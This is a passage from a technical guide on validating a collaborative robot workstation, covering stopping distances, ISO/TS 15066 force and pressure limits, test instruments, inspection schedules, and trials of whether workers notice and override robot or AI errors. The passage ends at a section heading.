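A robot's stopping time can depend heavily on the type of stop. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) used a reference stopping time of 400 milliseconds, which assumed that the system cut the power. When the system held the arm in its last position under control, average stopping times were below 86 milliseconds, whether one or two people walked into the danger zone. An emergency stop and a scanner stop on the same arm can therefore need quite different distances.

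The researchers' conclusion that the robot is guaranteed to stop in time is stronger than their tests support. They averaged their measurements over 20 zone changes per test, and an average doesn't show how long the slowest stop took. They also started timing only when the system reported a person in the zone, so their measurements leave out the time needed to detect the person.

In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a UR10e cobot with a pressure-sensitive skin took a median of 0.22 seconds to stop fully after the skin detected contact, and travelled a median of 1.5 cm. Half of the stops took 0.22 seconds or longer, so these medians cannot serve as limits either.

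A robot's stopping time and distance need to be measured, because its safety settings give only upper limits. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) used a UR10e whose safety configuration allowed a stopping time of 300 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 30 cm. An arm that brakes steadily from 1.0 m/s in 300 milliseconds needs only 15 cm, and a team that has measured this can place its scanner more precisely.

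### How much distance the scanner has to keep

If a scanner is supposed to stop the arm before a person can touch it, the stop has to begin while the person is still far enough away. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the formula for this protective separation distance from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a colleague walks towards the fetching area at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. The reaction time is 0.1 seconds, after which the arm brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds.

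| Term | What it covers | At the example bench |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The distance the person walks until the arm stands still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | The distance the arm travels during the reaction time | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | The distance the arm travels while braking, at half its initial speed on average | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor and its position |
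| Z_d | The error in measuring the person's position | Depends on the sensor |
| Z_r | The error in the robot's position | Depends on the arm |

The first three terms add up to 0.89 m, and the allowances can double this. A scanner near the floor detects a leg, but the person's hand may already be 85 cm ahead of the leg. Adding this 85 cm and 10 cm for measurement error brings the distance to 1.84 m.

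Most of the 0.89 m comes from the colleague's movement. Slowing the arm to 0.25 m/s reduces the distance only to 0.70 m if the stop takes just as long, because the colleague still walks 0.64 m. Shortening the reaction time helps more. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the calculation must use the worst-case response time of every component. If a camera system normally needs 0.1 seconds but sometimes 0.2, the calculation has to use 0.2, and the distance grows from 0.89 to 1.15 m.

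The robot's part of the distance also changes as the robot moves. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* calculates the space that the arm, its tool and anything attached to the tool could sweep through if a stop began at a given moment. This allows a smaller distance while the arm is moving slowly, but if a bench has only one fixed scanner field, that field has to be set for the largest distance.

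The formula also shows why a scanner cannot protect the worker who is fitting parts. For distances below 0.5 m, the specification assumes a human speed of 2.0 m/s. In the 0.4 seconds the arm needs to stop, a hand could move 80 cm, so an arm that has to hand over a housing can't stay far enough away. On the worker's side of the bench, limits on the arm's force and pressure have to prevent injury.

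### Why a stop pressed by hand comes too late

If there is no scanner, someone has to notice the danger and press the emergency stop. Suppose this takes 1.2 seconds. The arm covers 1.2 m before the stop signal starts, another 10 cm during the reaction time and 15 cm while braking. It stops after 1.45 m, compared with 25 cm when the scanner triggers the stop. A colleague who kept walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would cover 2.56 m in that time, so the two would need to be about 4 m apart at the start.

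The 1.2 seconds is an assumption, which the team can replace with times measured in its trials with workers. Someone holding a housing in both hands may need longer. But even if a worker had a finger on the button and needed only 0.3 seconds, the arm would travel 55 cm, more than twice as far as with the scanner.

At 0.25 m/s, the arm travels 36 cm after the same 1.2 seconds, if braking still takes 0.3 seconds. That is short enough to help a setter standing well clear, but not one whose fingers are 10 cm from the fixture.

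This is why Annex III of the Machinery Regulation allows emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards. An employer cannot justify removing the scanner by adding a second emergency stop. The emergency stop is still worth testing carefully because it can end an ongoing danger, such as an arm pressing on a hand or a conveyor pulling in a sleeve.

### Simulating faults and checking restarts

Some faults show only after something else has failed, so a technician has to cause that failure deliberately, with nobody near the arm. An emergency stop button usually has two separate circuits, so that one can fail without disabling it. The technician disconnects one circuit and presses the button. The arm should stop, and the controller should then prevent a restart until the circuit works again. If the arm can restart, a fault in the other circuit could later disable the button without anyone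 noticing.

The technician also unplugs the scanner, shuts off the compressed air, and cuts the power while the arm is carrying a housing. The arm has to stop each time without dropping the housing. In the same session, the technician should unplug the network cable, as suggested earlier for the new requirement in the Machinery Regulation. For the emergency stop, the technician should also check that the timer cuts the power to the motors when the drives fail to slow the arm.

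For the restart tests, the tester follows the restart steps in the table of stops one at a time and checks that nothing moves before the last step. Two people then walk into the fetching area and one leaves. If the arm starts moving while the other is still inside, the integrator has to correct the scanner's coverage before the bench can resume automatically. Finally, a tester tries to reach the reset button from inside the danger zone, then tapes the button down to see whether the controller detects that it is being held.

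### The limits for force and pressure

Where the arm may touch the worker, someone has to measure how hard it presses. The limits depend on the body part and on whether the arm knocks it aside (transient contact) or traps it against something, such as the fixture (quasi-static contact).

For the hand, Svarny and colleagues cite limits from the 2016 edition of ISO/TS 15066 of 280 N for a transient contact and 140 N for a quasi-static one, roughly the weight of 29 kg and 14 kg. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics*, report that this document gave values for 29 areas of the body and that ISO 10218-2:2025 has taken over its main principles. The test plan should cite the value in the 2025 standard for each body part the arm can reach.

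The limits are set roughly at the onset of pain rather than injury. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, they draw on published injury data and on a University of Mainz study that pressed a small plunger against volunteers to find their pain thresholds. Svarny and colleagues note that researchers still argue about these limits.

Pressure needs its own limit because the same force hurts more on a smaller area. According to IBF Solutions, force is usually the deciding limit for broad surfaces such as the robot arm, and pressure for sharp-edged tools and workpieces. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, describe the limits for Class I, the new class of very weak robots, as 10 kg of moving mass, 250 mm per second and 50 N. On a contact area of 0.5 cm², 50 N amounts to 100 N/cm², which they say is below the onset of pain. If the unfinished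 edge of a housing concentrated the same force on 0.1 cm², the pressure would be 500 N/cm².

### How fast the arm may move near a hand

The 2016 specification contains a formula for estimating a permissible speed before any measurement:

v ≤ (F / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part, which is 75,000 N/m for the hand. The robot's effective mass, m_R, is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, and m_H is the mass of the body part. If the moving parts of the arm at the bench weigh 20 kg, the gripper 1 kg and the housing 3 kg, the effective mass is 14 kg. A trapped hand cannot give way, so engineers treat its mass as infinite and the last term disappears. With the limit of 140 N, the arm may move at up to 0.14 m/s.

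An arm that fetches housings at 1.0 m/s therefore has to slow down considerably before it lowers one into the fixture. Even at the lower speed, pressing a stop button would not prevent contact if the worker's hand is 10 cm below the housing, because the housing would reach the hand in about 0.7 seconds, half a second before the worker is assumed to press the button.

The specification is ambiguous about an arm that traps a hand and immediately backs off, as the one at the bench does. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, show that it defines the two types of contact in conflicting ways. By one definition the contact is quasi-static, because the hand cannot move away. By another it resembles a transient contact, because it is over so quickly. Applied to the example bench, the possible readings give very different speeds:

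| Reading | Force limit | Mass of the hand | Permissible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient, and the hand can move away | 280 N | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Transient, but the hand is held in place | 280 N | Infinite | 0.27 m/s |
| Quasi-static | 140 N | Infinite | 0.14 m/s |

The first reading makes no physical sense for a hand pinned against a fixture, though a tester following the text could arrive at it. Kirschner and colleagues consider it most realistic to treat the contact as short but constrained, which supports the second reading. A cautious integrator would start at 0.14 m/s and move to the higher speed only if measurements on the finished bench show that the arm reliably releases the hand.

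The formula also depends on the mass of the arm's moving parts, which manufacturers do not always publish. Kirschner and colleagues tested four commercial cobots and found reliable manufacturer data for only one.

### What measurements on real cobots found

The force of a collision depends heavily on where in the robot's workspace it happens, which the formula does not account for. Svarny and colleagues drove two cobots, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a measuring instrument 934 times, at different speeds and positions. Forces varied by more than 100% between positions.

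At 0.3 m/s, the formula predicts a force of about 320 N for the UR10e at every position. The model that Svarny and colleagues fitted to their measurements gives about 450 N at a point 61 cm from the base and 14 cm above it, and about 210 N at 89 cm out and 46 cm up. Relying on the formula would have been dangerous at the first point and would have slowed the robot unnecessarily at the second. Turning the arm to a different side at the same distance and height changed the force by at most 10 N.

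Contact force and stopping distance are therefore at their worst in different arm positions. The tester should measure stopping distance with the arm stretched out, and clamping force where the arm works low and close to its base. For the same reason, an integrator who places the fixture further from the base may be able to run the arm faster there, provided the stopping distance at that reach is still acceptable.

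After the impact, the UR10e bounced back every time, so the force disappeared quickly, while the KUKA arm kept oscillating against the instrument. At a point 80 cm out and 40 cm up, the UR10e's permissible speed is 0.36 m/s if the higher limit of 280 N applies and 0.16 m/s if the lower limit does. Svarny and colleagues warn that their results do not apply to other robots or other directions of movement.

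Padding can allow a robot to move faster. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) tested a touch-sensitive skin connected to the emergency stop and found that 0.45 m/s was possible where the formula allowed 0.13 m/s. But the skin does not cover the edge of a housing in the gripper, so pressure may still limit the speed at the bench.

An integrator can use such models to decide where to measure, but they cannot replace the measurement. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-2:2025 requires physical tests of the force and pressure limits and allows simulation only for finding possible points of contact.

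### Measuring a trapped hand at the bench

COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021) describes a test instrument that imitates the body part with a spring and a soft cover. A sensor under the spring records the force over time, and a thin foil on top records the highest pressure. The support must be at least 20 times as stiff as the stiffest spring, because a support that gives way would distort the result.

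The robot has to run as it will in production, with the final program, the real gripper and a real housing. The tester switches it on an hour beforehand to warm it up and turns off any force-reducing feature that is not safety-rated. The arm then strikes the instrument at each point where the risk assessment found that it could trap someone. A typical case is a worker who reaches in to straighten a part that has slipped.

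COVR recommends three repetitions for each combination of position, tool and workpiece. If the bench has four places where the arm can trap a hand, and the gripper may be empty or full at each, this makes 24 impacts. The bench passes only if the highest force and pressure in every impact stay within their limits, both in the first half second and afterwards, regardless of the average.

Hartmann and colleagues point out that a rigid support for the measuring instrument works for testing trapping but exaggerates the force of a free collision, because a real arm or shoulder would give way. For free collisions, researchers have tried mounting the instrument on a pendulum or a sliding guide.

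### How far to trust the instrument

Two certified instruments can give different readings for the same impact. Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022), in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*, used a linear motor and a pendulum to test three commercial models. The peak forces measured by the instruments differed by about 5% on average and by up to 10% with the same settings. Under fast movements, the instrument with the heaviest moving parts began to oscillate and showed peaks 10% to 25% too high.

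Impact readings that are too low are more worrying than readings that are too high, which only make the robot slower than necessary. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that standard instruments underestimate the peak of impacts lasting less than about a hundredth of a second, because the instruments' own mass and damping absorb part of it.

Test results also vary with the people doing the tests and the test set-up. For *Analysis of Interlaboratory Safety Related Tests*, Scibilia, Valori and colleagues (2021) had several laboratories perform the same tests because integrators were unsure how to measure reliably. Hartmann and colleagues report that small differences in the rigidity of the test stand caused large deviations in that comparison, and that the pressure sensors were especially unreliable with curved tools.

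ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) has since set out a common test method, ISO/PAS 5672, with requirements for the instrument's design, calibration and sensors. DTI follows this method. Buyers can also ask whether a laboratory compares its results with those of other laboratories. *Proficiency Testing for Contact Force Evaluation in Collaborative Robot Systems* (Rathmair, Haspl and Hofbaur, 2021) proposed three rounds of such comparisons in Austria.

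The pass mark should leave room for these errors. If the limit is 140 N and instruments can differ by 10%, the team could require a reading of no more than 127 N. A reading of 135 N is within the limit, but another instrument might give one above it. The simplest remedy is to slow the arm slightly at the point measured. The report should name the instrument, spring and cover, because a later result with different ones is hard to compare.

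### When a change means testing again

The COVR protocol requires a new validation after any change to the robot program. Taken literally, this means that a setter who moves a gripping position by 2 mm has to repeat all 24 impacts, which a small factory is unlikely to do. COVR also recommends storing a backup of the tested program and locking the controller so that only authorised people can change the program.

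A better rule for the bench is to repeat every test whose result the change could affect, and to have someone other than the setter decide which tests those are:

- A heavier housing or a higher speed affects both stopping distance and contact force.
- A sharper housing affects only the pressure, as long as its weight and the movement stay the same.
- A new position affects contact force if the arm could trap someone there.
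- Moving the bench or the scanner affects the separation distance and the restart checks.
- A software update to the safety controller can affect every stop, so all 54 are due again.

The manual should list the tests needed after a part is replaced. The new robot standard, as quoted by Ferraro and colleagues, requires the manufacturer to specify which tests are necessary after a change of components or the addition of optional equipment that can affect safety functions.

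The test record should include the date, the tester, the load, the speed, the position and every reading, along with the program version and the safety settings. Many controllers display a checksum, a short code that changes whenever someone alters the settings. If the code on the screen differs from the one in the record, the record no longer matches the bench's current setup.

### Periodic inspection

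Directive 2009/104/EC requires periodic inspections, and tests where appropriate, of work equipment that can deteriorate in ways that lead to danger. It does not set an interval, so the employer must check national rules and the manufacturer's instructions. The following schedule would be reasonable for the example bench.

| Interval | What to test | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Each emergency stop, and whether anything blocks access to it | The worker and the team leader |
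| Every six months | The scanner's field, the enabling device and all restart checks | A technician |
| Every year | Stopping time and distance, simulated faults, and contact force at the two worst points | A competent person, with a laboratory for the force |

Weekly tests make sense for emergency stops because a jammed button goes unnoticed until someone presses it. If a button jams at a random time, the fault goes undetected for six months on average with yearly tests, and for three or four days with weekly tests. Testing every button on every shift would be too much because, with two shifts a day and 300 working days a year, the tests alone would bring each button to DGUV's limit of 6,500 operations in about 11 years.

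The yearly measurement is meant to catch gradual wear. If the braking time at the bench grows from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, the separation distance rises from 0.89 to 1.10 m before allowances, and a scanner field that was large enough at commissioning is now too small. The weekly test would not reveal the problem, because the arm would still stop every time someone pressed a button. Until a technician has repaired the arm, the employer can enlarge the scanner field or lower the speed limit in the safety settings. The employer then has to measure again before anyone returns to the bench.

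## Testing that workers can and do use their authority

Technical tests show that the example bench stops when somebody presses the button, but not that a worker will press it. A worker may react too slowly, not notice that something is wrong, or notice but do nothing because the line is behind target. A better-placed button helps only with slowness, so a trial has to show which of these problems occur at the bench.

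The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, lists several wrong assumptions about human oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and a suitable way to override the system. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs validation, because workload, automation bias or a badly placed approval step can weaken it. A factory can likewise validate its workers' final say.

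### How quickly people stop a robot

In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987) had nine men watch a robot arm move back and forth and hit a button if it went past its target. The arm did this in three of every 20 to 30 movements. When it moved at 15 cm per second, the men reacted in about 0.4 seconds and the arm overran by 6 cm. At 45 cm per second, they reacted in 0.25 seconds, probably because the overrun was easier to see, but the arm overran by 10.9 cm.

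These times are close to a best case, since the men had practised and knew overruns would come. In an earlier experiment that Helander and colleagues describe, people pressed a button to raise a robot arm, but it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it, but the times varied so much that the mean plus two standard deviations was 1.42 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds assumed earlier for the example bench.

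Very little of this time goes into moving the hand. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed the reach from the moment the hand left a touch pad. Twelve men without robot experience each made 60 stops from behind a barrier. Their average reach times ranged from 0.11 seconds for a large button on the front of the pendant to 0.17 seconds for a small one on the side. At the setting speed of 250 mm per second, the robot arm moves 1.5 cm in the extra 0.06 seconds. Once a button is within easy reach, making the robot's errors easier to see should save more time than moving the button again.

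A surprised person may also move without deciding to. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) had 29 people answer a quiz on a tablet while a cobot repeatedly approached them. The researchers then searched videos of the sessions for signs of startle, such as jerking shoulders or a frozen posture. Startle was most common on the first approach, when nobody was expecting the cobot. The researchers left that approach out of their model of startle, although it most resembles a real malfunction.

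In a follow-up with 11 people, the arm slowed down as it came closer. Kirschner and colleagues aimed to keep startle reactions at or below 15%. They report that they succeeded at five of six distances, but one of their two video coders counted 19% at 5 cm. At the closest distance, about 4 cm from the fingertips, the coders counted 25% and 50%, although the arm was moving at only 3 cm per second. The researchers warn against generalising from one robot and one task. The main lesson for a factory trial is that the team should analyse first reactions separately, because a worker can be taken by surprise only once.

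Questionnaires can miss reactions such as flinching. In *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*, five of ten participants flinched as the arm moved to the position nearest them, but none showed signs of fear or discomfort towards the robot.

### Whether people notice a wrong verdict

Some of the best evidence from a factory concerns quality inspection. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, recruited 56 employees at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, and analysed the results of 48. Each had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Everyone saw a quality score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking possible defects.

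| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct AI verdicts overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Time per image | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds |

The AI alone would have found 92.9% of the defective boards. Giving workers the final say with only a score therefore made defect detection worse, and even with the heatmap they barely matched the AI on this measure.

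The published accuracy implies that the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 images. The heatmap group therefore let through about four wrong verdicts in total, and the other group about 15. The difference is statistically significant, but a few particularly difficult images could strongly influence it.

A heatmap's benefit may also not carry over to other tasks. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists and chest X-rays, those with a heatmap overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong verdicts, while those without one overruled 57.7%. A project team should therefore test a heatmap with its own parts before paying for it. The test should include some correct verdicts with a misplaced highlight. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), a study of chocolate bars, included such cases.

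Errors are hardest to catch when nothing draws attention to them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. Participants caught only 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of missed cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish the people who caught a defect from those who missed it.

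The order of the tasks seems to have mattered too. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a trial that plants errors in quick succession will probably make workers look more vigilant than they are.

This study tested programmers in a laboratory, and catching a bug differs from seeing a crack, but studies of other occupations are no more encouraging. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.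 An article in The Parliament Magazine calls for the AI Act to mandate tests of human oversight. It describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after repeated use and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

People who notice an error may still not know what to do. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), participants were confused about their role and the next step when a robot failed and gave no response. Some found it helpful when the robot signalled the problem and asked for assistance. If the arm at the bench fails to grip a housing, a message such as "grip failed, please reposition" would show the worker that they need to act next.

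### Whether workers feel free to intervene

In *Filtering Touch*, an ethnography of industrial robots, an operator said that if a cobot swabs a mould incorrectly and defects turn up later, "then you are to blame". This gives operators a reason to intervene. But a line specialist in the same study said the cobot "makes me look good because all my targets are higher", which is a reason to leave it running.

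Helander and colleagues describe such pressures with signal detection theory, which separates how clearly a person can see a danger from how much evidence they want before acting. A worker can stop a dangerous movement, miss it, stop a safe movement needlessly, or correctly let a safe one continue. The best threshold for pressing the button is

β = (1 − p)/p × (a + c)/(b + d)

Here p is the share of movements that are dangerous, a is the benefit of letting a safe movement continue, and c is the loss from stopping one. The loss from missing a dangerous movement is b, and the benefit of stopping one is d. If β is 3, stopping a movement is worthwhile only when what the worker sees is at least three times as likely during a dangerous movement as during a safe one.

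If one movement in 1,000 is dangerous and (b + d) is 1,000 times (a + c), β is about 1. Suppose every needless stop leads to a tedious restart and a complaint from the supervisor, so that (a + c) triples for the worker. β then rises to 3, and the worker waits for stronger evidence before stopping the robot, although neither the robot nor the worker's eyesight has changed. Helander and colleagues point out that management influences this threshold through instructions and feedback, and that pressure to "keep the line moving" can set it too high.

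Social pressure can also make people hesitate to stop a robot, even without a production target. In a robot workshop for dancers, described in *Somatic Safety* (2025), a woman holding her hand over the stop button worried about interrupting a dancer who was enjoying the session. After pressing it, she was unsure whether she had done so properly. Workers should therefore practise real stops, including unnecessary ones, until stopping the robot feels ordinary.

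### How little of the evidence comes from factories

*Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025) reviews 46 studies, all but two of them carried out in laboratories. It identifies only 61 of the 1,031 participants as workers. Another 436 were students or researchers, and the occupation of 514 is unknown. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on overseeing AI has a similar gap, because most of it is conceptual or uses artificial tasks.

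European projects have tested cobots and other automation with factory workers, but mostly to develop the technology and find out whether people accept it. EFFRA, an association for European manufacturing research, summarises one pilot in which workers found automation helpful, especially for exhausting tasks, but considered augmented-reality headsets too heavy to wear for long. The SOPHIA project worked with Volkswagen and Hankamp Gears to design cobots that help workers, according to the European Commission. Such pilots can reveal problems like a heavy headset or an awkward gripper, but they are weak evidence about whether workers can and do override cobots, since people can like a robot and still miss its mistakes.

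Most trials are short, so novelty is another problem. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), researchers watched people use a coffee robot outside the laboratory, and 42.8% of returning users disengaged over time, for example by looking at their phones. A factory that tests workers only in their first week with the robot will probably see them at their most attentive.

### A trial for the example bench

The trial could involve 12 of the people who work at the plant's six cobot benches. They should include the shortest and tallest, someone left-handed, someone who wears hearing protection, an agency worker and at least one person who dislikes the robot. If only 12 people ever work there, the team can include them all.

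| Question | What happens | Amount | What the team measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can workers override in time? | During normal work, a lamp tells the worker to stop the arm or reject a part | 25 signals for each worker, 300 in all | Share completed in time, slowest response |
| Do they notice errors? | In an ordinary shift, the camera passes prepared faulty housings and the arm once heads for the wrong tray | 60 wrong verdicts and 12 wrong movements | Share caught, time to override, needless overrides |
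| Do they feel free to act? | An outsider goes through every missed error with the worker | All missed errors and a short questionnaire | Errors noticed but let pass, workload, perceived control |

The lamp signals workers to respond, so they don't have to notice a problem themselves, and a slow response must come from the controls or the worker's posture. The team should give signals when workers have both hands full as well as when their hands are free. It can split the 300 signals among several controls, and should replace any emergency stop button used for a large share of them.

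If the camera already misses six faulty parts, planting five faulty housings per worker for the noticing test brings the total to about 11 wrong verdicts among 600 parts, or just under 2%. That is far closer to normal work than the 14% rate of defective boards at Siemens. The faults should vary, because Dissanayake and colleagues found that detection ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Each planted housing needs a hidden mark and an entry on a list, and nobody should ship the batch until all the planted housings have been recovered.

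The wrong movement has to be harmless. The arm can take a housing to the wrong tray along a path the integrator has already validated. The team must never disable a safeguard or send the arm towards a person to see how they react.

The production target should stay in force during the trial, because a trial without one would reveal little about normal working conditions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that some studies found people relied more on automation when rushed, while others found they relied on it less. Repeating the trial on a second shift with the target suspended would show which applies at this bench. Half the workers should do the shift without the target first, because otherwise practice could explain any difference between the two shifts.

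*Stuck on Suggestions* also describes a direct measure of automation bias, which is how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. A factory can measure this by having workers judge the same photographs before and after seeing the camera's verdicts. This separates workers who can't recognise a crack from those who recognise it but defer to the camera.

The team should also count needless overrides, because a worker could catch every error simply by rejecting every part. If workers overruled correct verdicts as often as the Siemens workers who were given only a score, they would reject about 39 good parts a shift. At the heatmap group's rate, they would reject about eight.

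The interviews help explain why workers let some wrong verdicts stand. Suppose workers catch 42 of the 60 wrong verdicts. Of the other 18, they say they did not see 11, saw two after the housing had left the tray, and saw five but let them pass because they were behind. A bigger tray would help with the two, and a better screen perhaps with the 11. Only a change in how the plant handles its target would help with the five. Five is probably an underestimate, because people may not remember accurately or may not want to admit that they let a part go.

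### What 30 or 300 trials can prove

The failure rate can be above zero even if a trial has no failures. If each attempt fails with probability r, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Attempts without a failure | The true failure rate could still be as high as |
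|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If all 30 attempts to stop the arm succeed, the true failure rate could still be nearly one in ten. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a failure, or about 470 if one fails. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, which no factory will run. This is another reason to rely on scanners and force limits to protect people and keep the stop button as a backup.

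The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by the same person are not. A worker with short arms may fail most of their 25 attempts while everyone else succeeds every time. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 25 attempts each and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 300 attempts count as about 88 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to over 3%.

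For questions about people, testing more workers is better than testing the same workers more often. Even if all 12 workers can reach the knee bar, up to 22% of a larger workforce might be unable to. New workers should try every control before their first shift.

Catch rates are just as uncertain. Forty-two out of 60 is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 80%, and the range could be even wider because each worker contributed five results. If a team changes the screen and the rate rises to 75% in a second trial, that does not show that the new screen is better.

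A small trial is much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If a difficulty affects one worker in five, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 12 participants will run into it. The team should fix any problem that occurs, even once, and draw only cautious conclusions from what went well.

### Consent when the participants are employees

As with data collection, employees may feel unable to refuse a trial that their employer wants. At Siemens, all 56 available workers on one shift took part, with written consent and no extra pay. This turnout could mean that everyone was interested or that nobody dared to decline.

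Recruitment through the employer also affects why people take part. *The Social Triad Model* describes a study at a non-unionised manufacturer where staff volunteered mainly because they were worried about retraining, safety or losing their jobs to robots. Someone worried about losing their job may hide difficulties to avoid looking replaceable.

An outsider, such as a university researcher or the occupational health service, should therefore recruit participants and keep the list. Supervisors will see who is at the bench, so people who decline should be able to do a similar-looking session, such as a screen tutorial, at the same time. Participants should receive their normal pay, including the average bonus, and be able to stop at any time without giving a reason. Until the outsider has pooled the results, participants should also be able to have their data deleted. Managers should get only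 the pooled figures. If one person cannot reach the knee bar, the outsider should report that the bar is too far away, without mentioning the person.

Planted errors require some secrecy, because workers who know when to expect them will look harder. The team can ask for consent to a four-week period in which errors may occur on some shifts, and explain each error fully on the day it occurs. Workers will still be a little more alert than usual, so the measured catch rate is likely to be too high. Hiding the trial altogether would give a more realistic figure once, but workers would then suspect that every later mistake was a test.

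### What to record once the bench is running

Because a trial covers only a few shifts and habits form over months, the bench should record each stop, rejected verdict and changed task proposal during normal operation, with the time, the phase of the work and what happened next. Near misses, such as a hand pulled away just before the arm arrived, need a separate form because the robot does not detect them.

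The most informative entries cover what happens after a stop. Stopping the bench for six minutes to examine a suspicious movement means four fewer housings. With three hours left in the shift and an unchanged target, the worker then has to finish each remaining housing in 87 seconds instead of 90. After five such stops, it would be 77 seconds. The employer should lower the target automatically to account for justified stops, because a worker who has to ask for this will ask less and less often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise says, in general terms, that overriding should not harm the careers of people measured on throughput.

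Records can also suggest that somebody has defeated a safeguard. If a scanner covers a busy aisle but detects nobody for a week, a technician should check it. Another warning sign is that stops become rarer after the target rises. Searching for the culprit will mostly teach people to hide the tampering better, so the team should look for the nuisance that prompted it, as with a taped-down reset button.

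### When the override count falls to zero

According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This is a good rule for long periods but too strict for short ones. Suppose workers at the bench have been rejecting an average of two housings a shift that the machine had passed. A shift without rejections would occur by chance about one time in seven, but five in a row would occur only about one time in 22,000.

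A useful rule is to wait until the old rate would have produced three overrides. If the rate hasn't changed, the chance of seeing none by then is about 5%. The wait is a day or two at two overrides a shift, and three weeks at one a week.

Even a convincing zero has several possible explanations, and the team can check each of them:

- The camera or the housings may have improved. In that case, the blind sample of 30 parts a shift should contain fewer wrong verdicts than before. At an error rate of 1%, though, a week of samples contains only one or two, so this check takes a month.
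- Workers may have stopped looking. Five planted faulty housings are enough to reveal a collapse, because workers who still caught 70% would miss all five only about once in 400 times.
- Workers may see faults but avoid the button. Rejected housings then turn up in a box under the bench, or complaints from the next station rise while the log stays empty.
- The button or the log may be broken. A technician can press "reject" and see whether an entry appears.

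A sudden rise in overrides is just as ambiguous, since the cause could be a dirty lens, a bad delivery of castings or a worker who has just learned that rejecting is allowed. Managers should never set a minimum number of overrides, which would lead to needless rejections, or a maximum, which would discourage workers from objecting.

### Logs that don't monitor individuals

The same log that reveals a faulty camera can also show that one worker stops the arm three times as often as the others. A supervisor may think this worker is slow when the worker actually sees problems the others miss. Comparing workers this way would discourage overrides and make the log useless for what the employer wanted to learn from it.

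As with step-back requests, leaving out names is not enough to keep workers anonymous, so the plant can combine data from the six benches over four weeks and release a figure only if at least five people contributed to it. Detailed entries can stay locked for three months, and a manager and a safety delegate can open them together after an accident. Workers should be able to see their own figures.

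Pooling hides a single worker who cannot reach the button, or one who approves everything. The plant can check reach when people start at the bench and use planted housings to find workers who approve everything. Only the worker and a trainer see the results from the planted housings. If management and the workers' representatives can't agree on such limits, the employer should do without individual entries and rely on blind samples and planted parts. It would lose some detail about when overrides happen, but workers would have less reason to avoid the button.

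### What checklists are worth

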